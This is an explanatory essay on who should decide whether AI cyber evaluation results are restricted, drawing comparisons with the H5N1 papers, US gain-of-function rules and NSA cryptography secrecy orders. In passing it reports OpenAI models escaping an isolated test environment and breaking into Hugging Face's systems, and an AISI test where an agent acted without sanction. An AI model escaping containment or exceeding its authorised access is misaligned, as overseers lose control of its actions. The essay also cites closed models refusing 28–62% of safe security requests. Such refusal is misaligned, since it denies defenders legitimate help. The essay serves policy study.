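# Dual-use research norms for AI cyber evaluations: who decides when results should be restricted

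## What a cyber evaluation shows, and what can be restricted

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a model, as do public bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The purpose is mostly defensive. People who run company networks want to know early if a new model can break into them, and the developer has to choose its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get from the model.

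The results can also help attackers. A criminal group that reads about a model breaking into a well-maintained network learns which model to try and that the attempt may be worth the money. This makes the testing dual-use research, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Biologists, cryptographers and software security researchers have all had to decide whether to withhold such results, and they reached quite different conclusions about who should decide. AI companies and governments faced the same decision several times during 2026. Much of their evidence came from test results, which are harder to interpret than they appear.

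### How the tests work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, sorts the common evaluation methods in its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The method that takes the fewest resources is a set of security questions, often multiple choice. Anyone can repeat the test and use it to compare models, but the answers may have been in a model's training data, and once every model scores near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

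In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in an isolated system, gives the model ordinary hacking tools and checks whether it retrieves the flag. Success is unambiguous, but the model is told exactly what to look for, which a real intruder often doesn't know.

A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network of machines and services in which an attacker has to complete many stages in order. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI concedes that its ranges have lacked active defenders and that models are not penalized for triggering alarms. A newer range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, still got through it with the model's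 safeguards switched off.

The most realistic tests ask a model to find unknown vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, in real products. The security company Irregular runs such tests on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither of the two models compared solved a challenge in the hardest tier. When a model succeeds, the tester learns of a vulnerability in something people depend on. A model can also find one by accident. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation built around already disclosed ones.

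### Why two honest testers can disagree

All these results depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget that a tester uses to bring out the most a model can do. Testers usually cap the budget in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 the cap hardly mattered, because models got stuck early and a larger budget helped little. AISI and Irregular then found, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the customary budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The runs cost around $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a developer's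 danger threshold.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured this effect by how long the tasks take a skilled person. One recent model succeeded four times in five on tasks of about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about four hours when it had 50 million. The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. AISI's trend line for models of the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Performance can keep rising past 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag suite were still improving when the budget ran out. When a model is still improving at that point, its score is a lower bound on what it can do.

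Repeated attempts matter in a different way, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times running is 0.95^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
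| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

If a model succeeds at a task about 5% of the time, a tester who makes five attempts will see only failures 77% of the time, and may well report that the model cannot do the task. A tester who makes fifty attempts will very probably report that it can. Both are honest, but the first tester has claimed too much, because five failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 45%. The example is realistic, since AISI's researchers made five attempts per task in the cyber data that McFadyen and colleagues used.

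AISI relays Irregular's suggestion to report the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, a break-in costs $200 on average. An attacker who needs to get in only once would care far more about that figure than about the success rate.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which tends to overstate the chance of success because a model brings the same gaps in its knowledge to a task every time. At the extreme, a model that always solves 5% of a set of tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 5%, and after fifty attempts at every task it has still solved only 5%. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, and where they fall seems to depend on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues split one computing budget across ten short attempts instead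 of a single long one, average success rose from 50% to 78% on a set of medical questions but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on hard mathematics. They did not make the comparison on cyber tasks, and each of the ten attempts was also shorter, so the results don't isolate the effect of independence. The figures still suggest caution about estimating an attacker's chances from one success rate. On a live network, attempts also affect one another. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then close the way in, or it may teach the attacker something useful for the next attempt.

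### From capability to risk

Even if testers agree on what a model can do, they haven't established how dangerous it is, because that depends on who might use it and what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The ladder is the money, skill, access and staff an actor already has, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. A model adds rungs to the ladder. The same added rungs may get an experienced gang through the gate, leave a novice well short of it, and make little difference to an intelligence service that was already through.

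On this account, an evaluator must specify the harm and the actor, find the bottleneck the model removes, and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. The evaluator must also ask which obstacles remain and whether defenders gain from the same ability. The percentage of capture-the-flag challenges a model solves provides only a small part of this information.

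Developers try to bridge the gap with thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise extra safeguards. The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected mostly concern models that greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks with no human involved. OpenAI's top level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and build working exploits (code or procedures that put a vulnerability to use) for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. One of Meta's thresholds takes defenders' speed into account by covering a model that can exploit critical flaws before defenders find and patch them.

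The Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of "significant" help, so each developer uses its own judgement. It also acknowledges that the frameworks barely address highly skilled state-backed groups, which could do the most harm, and that it is unclear which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds therefore leave much to the discretion of whoever applies them, usually the company that wants to sell the model.

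*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes a more basic complaint: risk depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much damage would follow, and benchmarks address only part of the first. The paper's example is phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords. Researchers had shown that language models write such emails well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. An industry group's count of attacks fell sharply when a provider of free web domains shut down, so writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing.

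That argument now holds only in part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own case study, which found moderate risk, covered chat assistants answering technical questions. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It is now hard to argue that the skills a model shows in a test have no effect outside it. But the incident was not a criminal campaign, and it doesn't show how many criminals will use such models or what they will do with them, so the 2025 complaint still holds on that point.

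Defenders' time to respond is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones, and AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. The Decoder put the lag at about four months in cyber tests. AISI reports a lag of six to ten months in its internal evaluations of 2025, and warns that the newer figure may not hold for the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

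### One skill for defence and attack

Deciding what to restrict is harder because testers can't measure defensive and offensive skill separately. To fix a flaw, a programmer first has to find it and understand how someone could reach it, and an attacker starts with the same work. When AISI had several recent models attack its own systems, every model found something worth patching.

No sharp line separates the two uses. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into analysis, which explains the flaw; a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger it, for example by making a program crash; and an exploit, which gains the attacker something, such as control of the machine. It counts analysis as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts graded them on a four-level scale by how close each was to a usable weapon.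 The scale does reflect real risk. Given proofs of concept from the top level, one open-weight model completed 26 of 27 exploits, compared with 15 without them. But even with detailed written guidance, the experts gave identical grades in only about half of paired comparisons, and in more than one in six they disagreed about whether an item was safe or risky. Reviewers deciding whether such material can be published should expect the same difficulty.

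Models are no better at telling risky requests from safe ones. Five of the seven closed models in the study refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

### What can be restricted

"Restricting the results" of an evaluation can mean restricting the model, a vulnerability it found, the elicitation method, or the published score.

Restricting the model hinders both attackers and defenders more than any other restriction does. A developer can keep the model in-house, add safeguards, or release it first to vetted users (staged access). OpenAI used staged access for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). These measures all depend on controlling access to the model, so they stop working once anyone publishes the weights.

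Security researchers usually find vulnerabilities in other people's products, and the makers of those products can fix them. Keeping a vulnerability secret is therefore useful only until users have installed the fix. This is why researchers have long practised coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and publish later.

Nobody can patch an elicitation method, and one that works on this year's model may well work on next year's. The general finding that longer runs get further is already public, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a protocol for elicitation experiments. But a tester might reasonably withhold a particular set of tools that multiplies a model's success rate. Readers then cannot interpret the score, as the 5% example shows. AISI wants evaluators to disclose at least their token, turn, time and cost limits.

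The score is the part of an evaluation that helps an attacker least, because it contains no instructions and shows only that something is possible and roughly what resources it takes. It is also the main evidence outsiders have for judging whether a developer was right to release or hold back a model, so a developer that withholds the score also shields its own decision from challenge. The test questions need secrecy too, but for a different reason. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for evaluation materials to be kept secure so that developers cannot game them.

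### Four decisions

Somebody also has to decide whether to run the test, whom to tell about the results, what to publish and whether to release the model. Each of these is a separate decision. In August 2026 OpenAI told the public that a coming model might have reached its Critical level, but held the model back. The later GPT-6.2 Astra launched about two weeks before AISI published its range results, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Running a test can itself be risky. The Hugging Face break-in began as an evaluation, and AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own routine cyber tests.

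Scientists who work on dangerous pathogens face the same four decisions, so the comparison is useful, but it is weaker where physical work is involved. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work. Causing harm with a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, whereas a working exploit needs only a computer. A software company, however, can release a fix within days, and there is no equivalent fix for the human immune system. Secrecy about a software flaw therefore matters a great deal at first and much less later.

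Cyber evaluation differs most from virology in the decision to run the test. A virologist who decides against making a new strain keeps that strain from existing, at least in that laboratory, whereas a developer that skips a cyber evaluation still has the model. AISI's view, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, is that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Without the test, the developer doesn't know how much of that ability the model has.

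## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers and the oversight of biology that followed

In 2011 two teams of virologists made new strains of H5N1 bird flu, and the dispute over publishing their methods shaped American policy on dangerous biology for the next fifteen years. People almost always caught H5N1 from poultry, and it had killed about 60% of those known to have had it. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to pass from person to person through the air, as seasonal flu does.

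### The experiments and the first review

Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread between them through the air. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

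Nobody accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who works on biosecurity, recounted the history in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Rotterdam laboratory had raised its containment level for the project and had to satisfy Dutch, European and American requirements. Fouchier had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. But the rules covered the safety of the laboratory and the experiment, and nobody had worked out in advance what to do with the results if the experiment succeeded.

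The question of whether to publish went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government had set up in 2004. The board advises the government on request and can't forbid anything. It has up to 25 voting members, with backgrounds ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It had considered one earlier case, in 2005, when it quickly supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, *Restricted Science*, 2014). In 2007 it also proposed a general system for overseeing dual-use research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

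*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full. The board wanted scientists and governments to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but it feared that the methods would let others build such a virus. The equivalent for a cyber evaluation would be to publish the score and withhold the elicitation method.

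### Why selective sharing failed

The board intended to let some people see the methods. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the details to recognize dangerous strains early, and the board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still get them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the plan, which was to print redacted papers in March 2012 and give authorized researchers the rest. That left about three months to set up a way to share the sensitive details.

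Nobody set up a way to share the full papers with selected readers only. Somebody would have had to hold the full text, decide who qualified in countries all over the world and stop the recipients from passing it on. US export controls made this harder, because they generally don't cover research that anyone can read but can cover details that an American institution sends privately to selected foreigners. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that controlled access would take too long to arrange and that publishing the full papers late would serve public health better than publishing redacted papers at once. The following month the American board, NSABB, still described a sharing mechanism as a critical need. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the lack of one only by saying that the questions were complex and that many of them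 were legal.

Without a channel for sharing the methods selectively, redaction would have kept them from the laboratories that the board wanted to help. In practice, the choice was now to publish the methods for everyone or for no one. Some 40 flu researchers had agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year.

### The reversal of March 2012

On 29 and 30 March the board met again in closed session. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their manuscripts and answered the members' questions, and the government had arranged a classified security briefing. This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

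The 12 and the 6 disagreed first about a factual question, how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. The majority thought that his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne, so the paper would not give anyone a usable weapon soon. The minority thought that the airborne virus looked as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would directly enable misuse. Fouchier had earlier called it probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make.

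They also differed over the benefits. The majority had become persuaded by new data from the field that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. It also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to withhold health information. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he believed a better understanding of the public health value had influenced the board.

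Outsiders couldn't judge which side had interpreted the evidence correctly, because the manuscripts were unpublished and part of the briefing was secret. The board did publish its vote and each side's reasons, while most later reviews of such research disclosed less.

Its recommendation went to the NIH director and the health secretary. According to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012), the health department would then consult the rest of the government and decide. The department accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, but *Science* did not publish Fouchier's until 22 June because he also had to deal with his own government.

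### The Dutch export licence

According to van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), the American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. On 8 March 2012, committees of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, discussed the research with two ministers and a state secretary (Tweede Kamer, 2012). Many officials wanted to stop publication but had no law written for the purpose. The only instrument they could find was a 2009 European regulation on exporting goods and knowledge that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export, so Fouchier needed a licence.

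The regulation exempts fundamental research. Fouchier said his work was fundamental, but van der Bruggen thought this was inconsistent with his descriptions elsewhere of the work as aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported that Fouchier said in mid-April he would submit the paper without a licence. The maximum penalties were six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest and received the licence by the end of the month. The European Society for Virology (2015) pointed out that it was still unclear whether he would have been free to publish in a European journal.

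Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem agreed with the government that publishing without a licence would have breached European rules against the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013). An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, finding that Erasmus had no case because it had already received the licence. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had the right to demand a licence.

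Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that scientists and lawyers mostly concluded that researchers still had to apply, and that anyone who wanted to contest the requirement should sue before applying. Few researchers will want to do that, since a lawsuit can delay a paper for years. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent commission to advise scientists at any stage. The government rejected this in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy objected that both offices were part of the government.

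### From reviewing research to refusing to fund it

The White House issued its first policy on dual-use biology research on 29 March 2012, the day the American board began its second meeting. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes the dispute surrounding it. The policy listed 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins, and seven effects that an experiment might produce, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new hosts or defeating a vaccine. A project needed special review only if it involved something from both lists. If the funding agency thought the risks were too high, it could ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily, have the work classified, or refuse or end the funding.

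Washington has since rewritten the rules several times, always with federal money as the main means of enforcement.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides, and when | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | Work on one of 15 agents that could have one of seven effects | The funding agency, on new proposals and current grants | Refusal or loss of funding |
| September 2014 policy | The same two lists | A committee at the researcher's institution, before and during the work; the agency approves its plan for reducing the risk | Loss of funding, possibly for other work at the institution too |
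| October 2014 pause | Experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | The White House, before new grants; NIH can make exceptions | No new funding |
| 2017 framework | Work likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | A health department panel advises before funding; the agency decides | No grant, or a grant with conditions |
| May 2024 policy | Longer lists of agents and effects, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Researcher and institution at the proposal stage, then the agency; a department panel also reviews the pandemic pathogens | Loss of funding and eligibility |
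| May 2025 executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Funding agencies, including for projects already under way | Suspension; up to five years without federal life-science grants |
| July 2026 policy | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven effects and do serious harm to society | A single federal board advises before funding; the agency decides | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility; possible liability for false statements |

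Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That summer US federal laboratories mistakenly shipped live anthrax and a dangerous flu strain, and found forgotten smallpox samples. Critics of the flu experiments had at first worried mainly about terrorists reading the papers, but now worried more that a virus would escape. The pause lasted until the health department set up its panel at the end of 2017.

In February 2022 the US government asked its advisory board to review both the rules on dual-use research and the separate rules on enhanced pandemic pathogens (NSABB, 2023). A 2024 policy merged the two sets of rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*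 describes as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NIH then ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest, according to a notice on the University of Maine's research compliance page.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026 and dropped the list of agents. The seven effects are nearly the same as in 2012, when they triggered a review. Now federal agencies cannot fund work that has a substantial risk of producing one of these effects and could do serious harm to society. Review is for uncertain cases, which the policy calls "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research.

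Before applying for money, a researcher must state in writing whether the work might fall under the policy. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps write an analysis of risks and benefits. The agency sends any such proposal it is considering to the new federal board, which should answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security is at stake. The agency then decides, and the policy gives researchers no appeal if the board has advised against their project. A researcher whose experiment turns out to be more dangerous than expected must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.

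The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "could consider" stricter review of sensitive manuscripts, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. A grant's risk plan can include warning the publisher before submission. Computer-only research, including the design of new biological agents with software, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will only monitor the combination of AI and biology.

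The government gave itself until mid-October 2026 to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that projects NIH paused in June 2025 remain suspended until the agencies finish their guidance. The policy also requires the board to be in place before the suspension ends.

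### How the reviews worked in practice

The first list was too narrow because it covered only agents that officials already feared. It contained no coronavirus, so the 2012 and 2014 policies did not apply to work on SARS or MERS. The 2017 framework solved that problem by covering pathogens according to what they could do, but the health department's panel reviewed only the projects that NIH and other funders referred to it. By early 2023 it had reviewed just three. Because the panel worked out of public view, outsiders could not tell whether very few projects were dangerous enough to need review or the funders were referring too few.

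Some of the experts on NSABB, which advises NIH and the health department, complained that the rules were vague and secretive, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaigning group that has pressed for years for records on this research. It also obtained emails about an informal NIH committee that decided during the pause which projects could go ahead. The group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in 2016 the committee's members privately debated whether coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology needed closer scrutiny, relied on assumptions and let the work proceed. The group has a clear point of view, but its account is based on the committee's correspondence.

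Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, defended the system's record in testimony to a Senate committee. She argued that the government had repeatedly re-examined and revised its rules over more than twenty years, with help from Congress, outside reports, advisory committees and public comment. This is a fair answer to the charge that officials neglected the subject, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants to know why a particular project passed review.

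Since 2025 most of the complaints have been about the burden of oversight. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the 2026 policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but even he considers the policy so uncertain that it could turn out too loose or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement from the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that shutting down these broadly defined categories of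 research would impede the response to future outbreaks.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents the new policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. It also says the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. The policy allows work on vaccines and other countermeasures, but its central test is whether research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that, much as the advisory board's members did over Fouchier's virus.

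Three reviews in about five years and 40 suspensions within months aren't strictly comparable, because reviews and suspensions are different actions and the definitions changed. But the incentives changed too. Under the 2017 framework, a funder that referred a project created problems for its own grant programme. After the 2025 order, a university that failed to flag a project risked losing its federal life-science funding for up to five years. I would expect the 2017 framework to miss dangerous projects and the 2025 order to catch harmless ones, and the numbers are consistent with that.

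### Which parts carry over to cyber evaluations

A list of triggers for review would also work for AI cyber evaluations if it described results. A list of named AI models would be out of date within months, just as the list of 15 agents did not cover a new virus. A rule could instead require testers to seek review after, for example, finding an unknown vulnerability in widely used software or developing an elicitation method that sharply raises success rates. The boundary would still be vague, as it is in biology, and developers already disagree about what counts as "significant" help to an attacker.

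Fouchier's project went through its checks before it began, and then succeeded in a way that surprised his own team. A review of the test plan alone would miss such a surprise, so the duty to stop and report within 24 hours may be the most useful single rule to copy. It adds little work when nothing goes wrong, and it suits cyber evaluation, where a model may do something during a run that nobody asked it to do.

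Institutional review is the easiest part for AI developers to copy, but also the easiest to weaken. A committee inside a developer can work quickly and see material that the company would never send outside. But a university reviewing a flu experiment seldom has billions of dollars at stake, whereas an AI company may be about to sell the model under review. The 2026 policy bars committee members with conflicts of interest, a rule that would be hard to apply to employees who own shares in the company. A better safeguard to borrow is the federal board's power to audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern. An outside body could audit a developer's decisions that results needed no special handling, which would catch cases that nobody refers for review.

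The expert-board model applies in part to AI cyber evaluations. NSABB showed that outside experts can change their minds on new evidence and publish their disagreement, and a cyber board would need the same access to confidential data and classified briefings. It would also have to work much faster than the H5N1 review, which took from October to March. Even the new board's 90 days would use up most of the four months or so that defenders may have before open-weight models catch up. The 30-day track is closer to what cyber work needs, and a company can sometimes patch a flaw within days. A board that meets only after someone raises a concern would often be too late, so it would have to exist beforehand, with members who already have clearances. A separate issue is whether the board is independent of the body that funds the work. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act*, a 2024 bill,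 proposed giving the review of life-science funding to an independent agency partly to secure that independence.

Selective sharing, which no one found a workable way to do in 2012, is easier with software flaws. Coordinated disclosure has an obvious recipient, the maker of the product, and a natural end date, when the flaw is fixed. Flu surveillance had no such recipient or end date. Elicitation methods are closer to the flu papers. Many testers could use them for good purposes, and a board that wanted to share them selectively would face the same questions as in 2012 about who qualifies and who keeps the copies.

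Control through funding hardly carries over from biology to AI. The US government can stop a flu experiment by refusing to pay for it, and a university with federal life-science grants must check all its work in the field, including work that others fund. The large AI developers get their money from investors and customers. A government can set conditions for academics it funds and can direct a public institute such as AISI, but the strongest models belong to companies that would lose no grant by ignoring the government. Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. The 2026 policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow its procedures, warning that failure to do so could affect their eligibility for funding later. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

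A government could require review through its own contracts with AI companies or by passing a law. If it does neither, it may use whatever existing law it can when a crisis comes, as the Dutch government did in 2012, when it used export law, and as the US Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

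## Cryptography research and the US National Security Agency, 1974–1994

American cryptographers faced export law 35 years before Fouchier did. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about a coming symposium on encryption. He warned that presenting the papers could expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which covered cryptography with military uses. Meyer signed as an IEEE member and gave only his home address. As Wallerstein recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own.

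Until the 1970s, serious cryptography was done almost entirely inside governments. Then businesses began to need it for their computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's history centre, calls Diffie and Hellman's ideas the foundation of most security protocols in regular use.

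The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Senate committee also thought the vagueness of the rules was bad for scholarship. In May 1978, the Justice Department wrote an opinion on whether the arms rules could lawfully restrict such research, but didn't publish it. The opinion became public through a House hearing in February 1980. By that year, the department had concluded that applying the rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. Lawsuits over exporting encryption code still continued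 into the 1990s.

### Two secrecy orders

The government had firmer powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent examiners compare applications with lists of sensitive subjects supplied by the defence agencies, and show the agencies any likely matches. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. All but 43 of the orders covered applications already marked as classified.

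An inventor could appeal a secrecy order to the commerce secretary. Only three appeals had reached the secretary since 1958, and each time the government lifted the order before a ruling. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. He could discuss its principles only with federal agents, and faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone else. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. He also had to name everyone he had sent his report to, although his department might already have sent copies to anyone who asked. At about the same time Carl Nicolai and two fellow inventors in Seattle received an order for a cheap voice scrambler. The Patent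 Office told them that the Army was responsible, but according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the order came from the NSA and the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy.

Publicity got both orders lifted, which the appeals procedure had not done. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, after his chancellor protested and newspapers took up the story. Nicolai's group went to the journal *Science* and got its order lifted in October.

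The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had requested it for material that was already in the open literature, and nobody inside the agency had a way to challenge the decision. Inman set up a higher-level committee to review such requests, including Nicolai's application. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes a declassified NSA history of that review. The research and communications-security directorates opposed secrecy, and one official pointed out that similar techniques were already public. The operations directorate wanted the order. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Under that rule, an internal review can prevent careless mistakes, but any real disagreement among the experts results in secrecy.

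### Inman's appeal for cooperation

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and asked for a dialogue with academics. Three months later he said in a public speech that the government had too little power over private cryptography. He worried that academics would rediscover methods the NSA used to read foreign messages, and foreign governments would then improve their ciphers. Published work might also undermine American encryption devices, which the NSA could not replace as quickly as a software company patches a flaw. Wallerstein explains that these devices stayed in use for decades. Some dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

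Inman accepted that any restriction should cover only a narrow core of information, that the government should have to justify it before a court, and that anyone who lost money should be compensated. Davida had received none of these protections.

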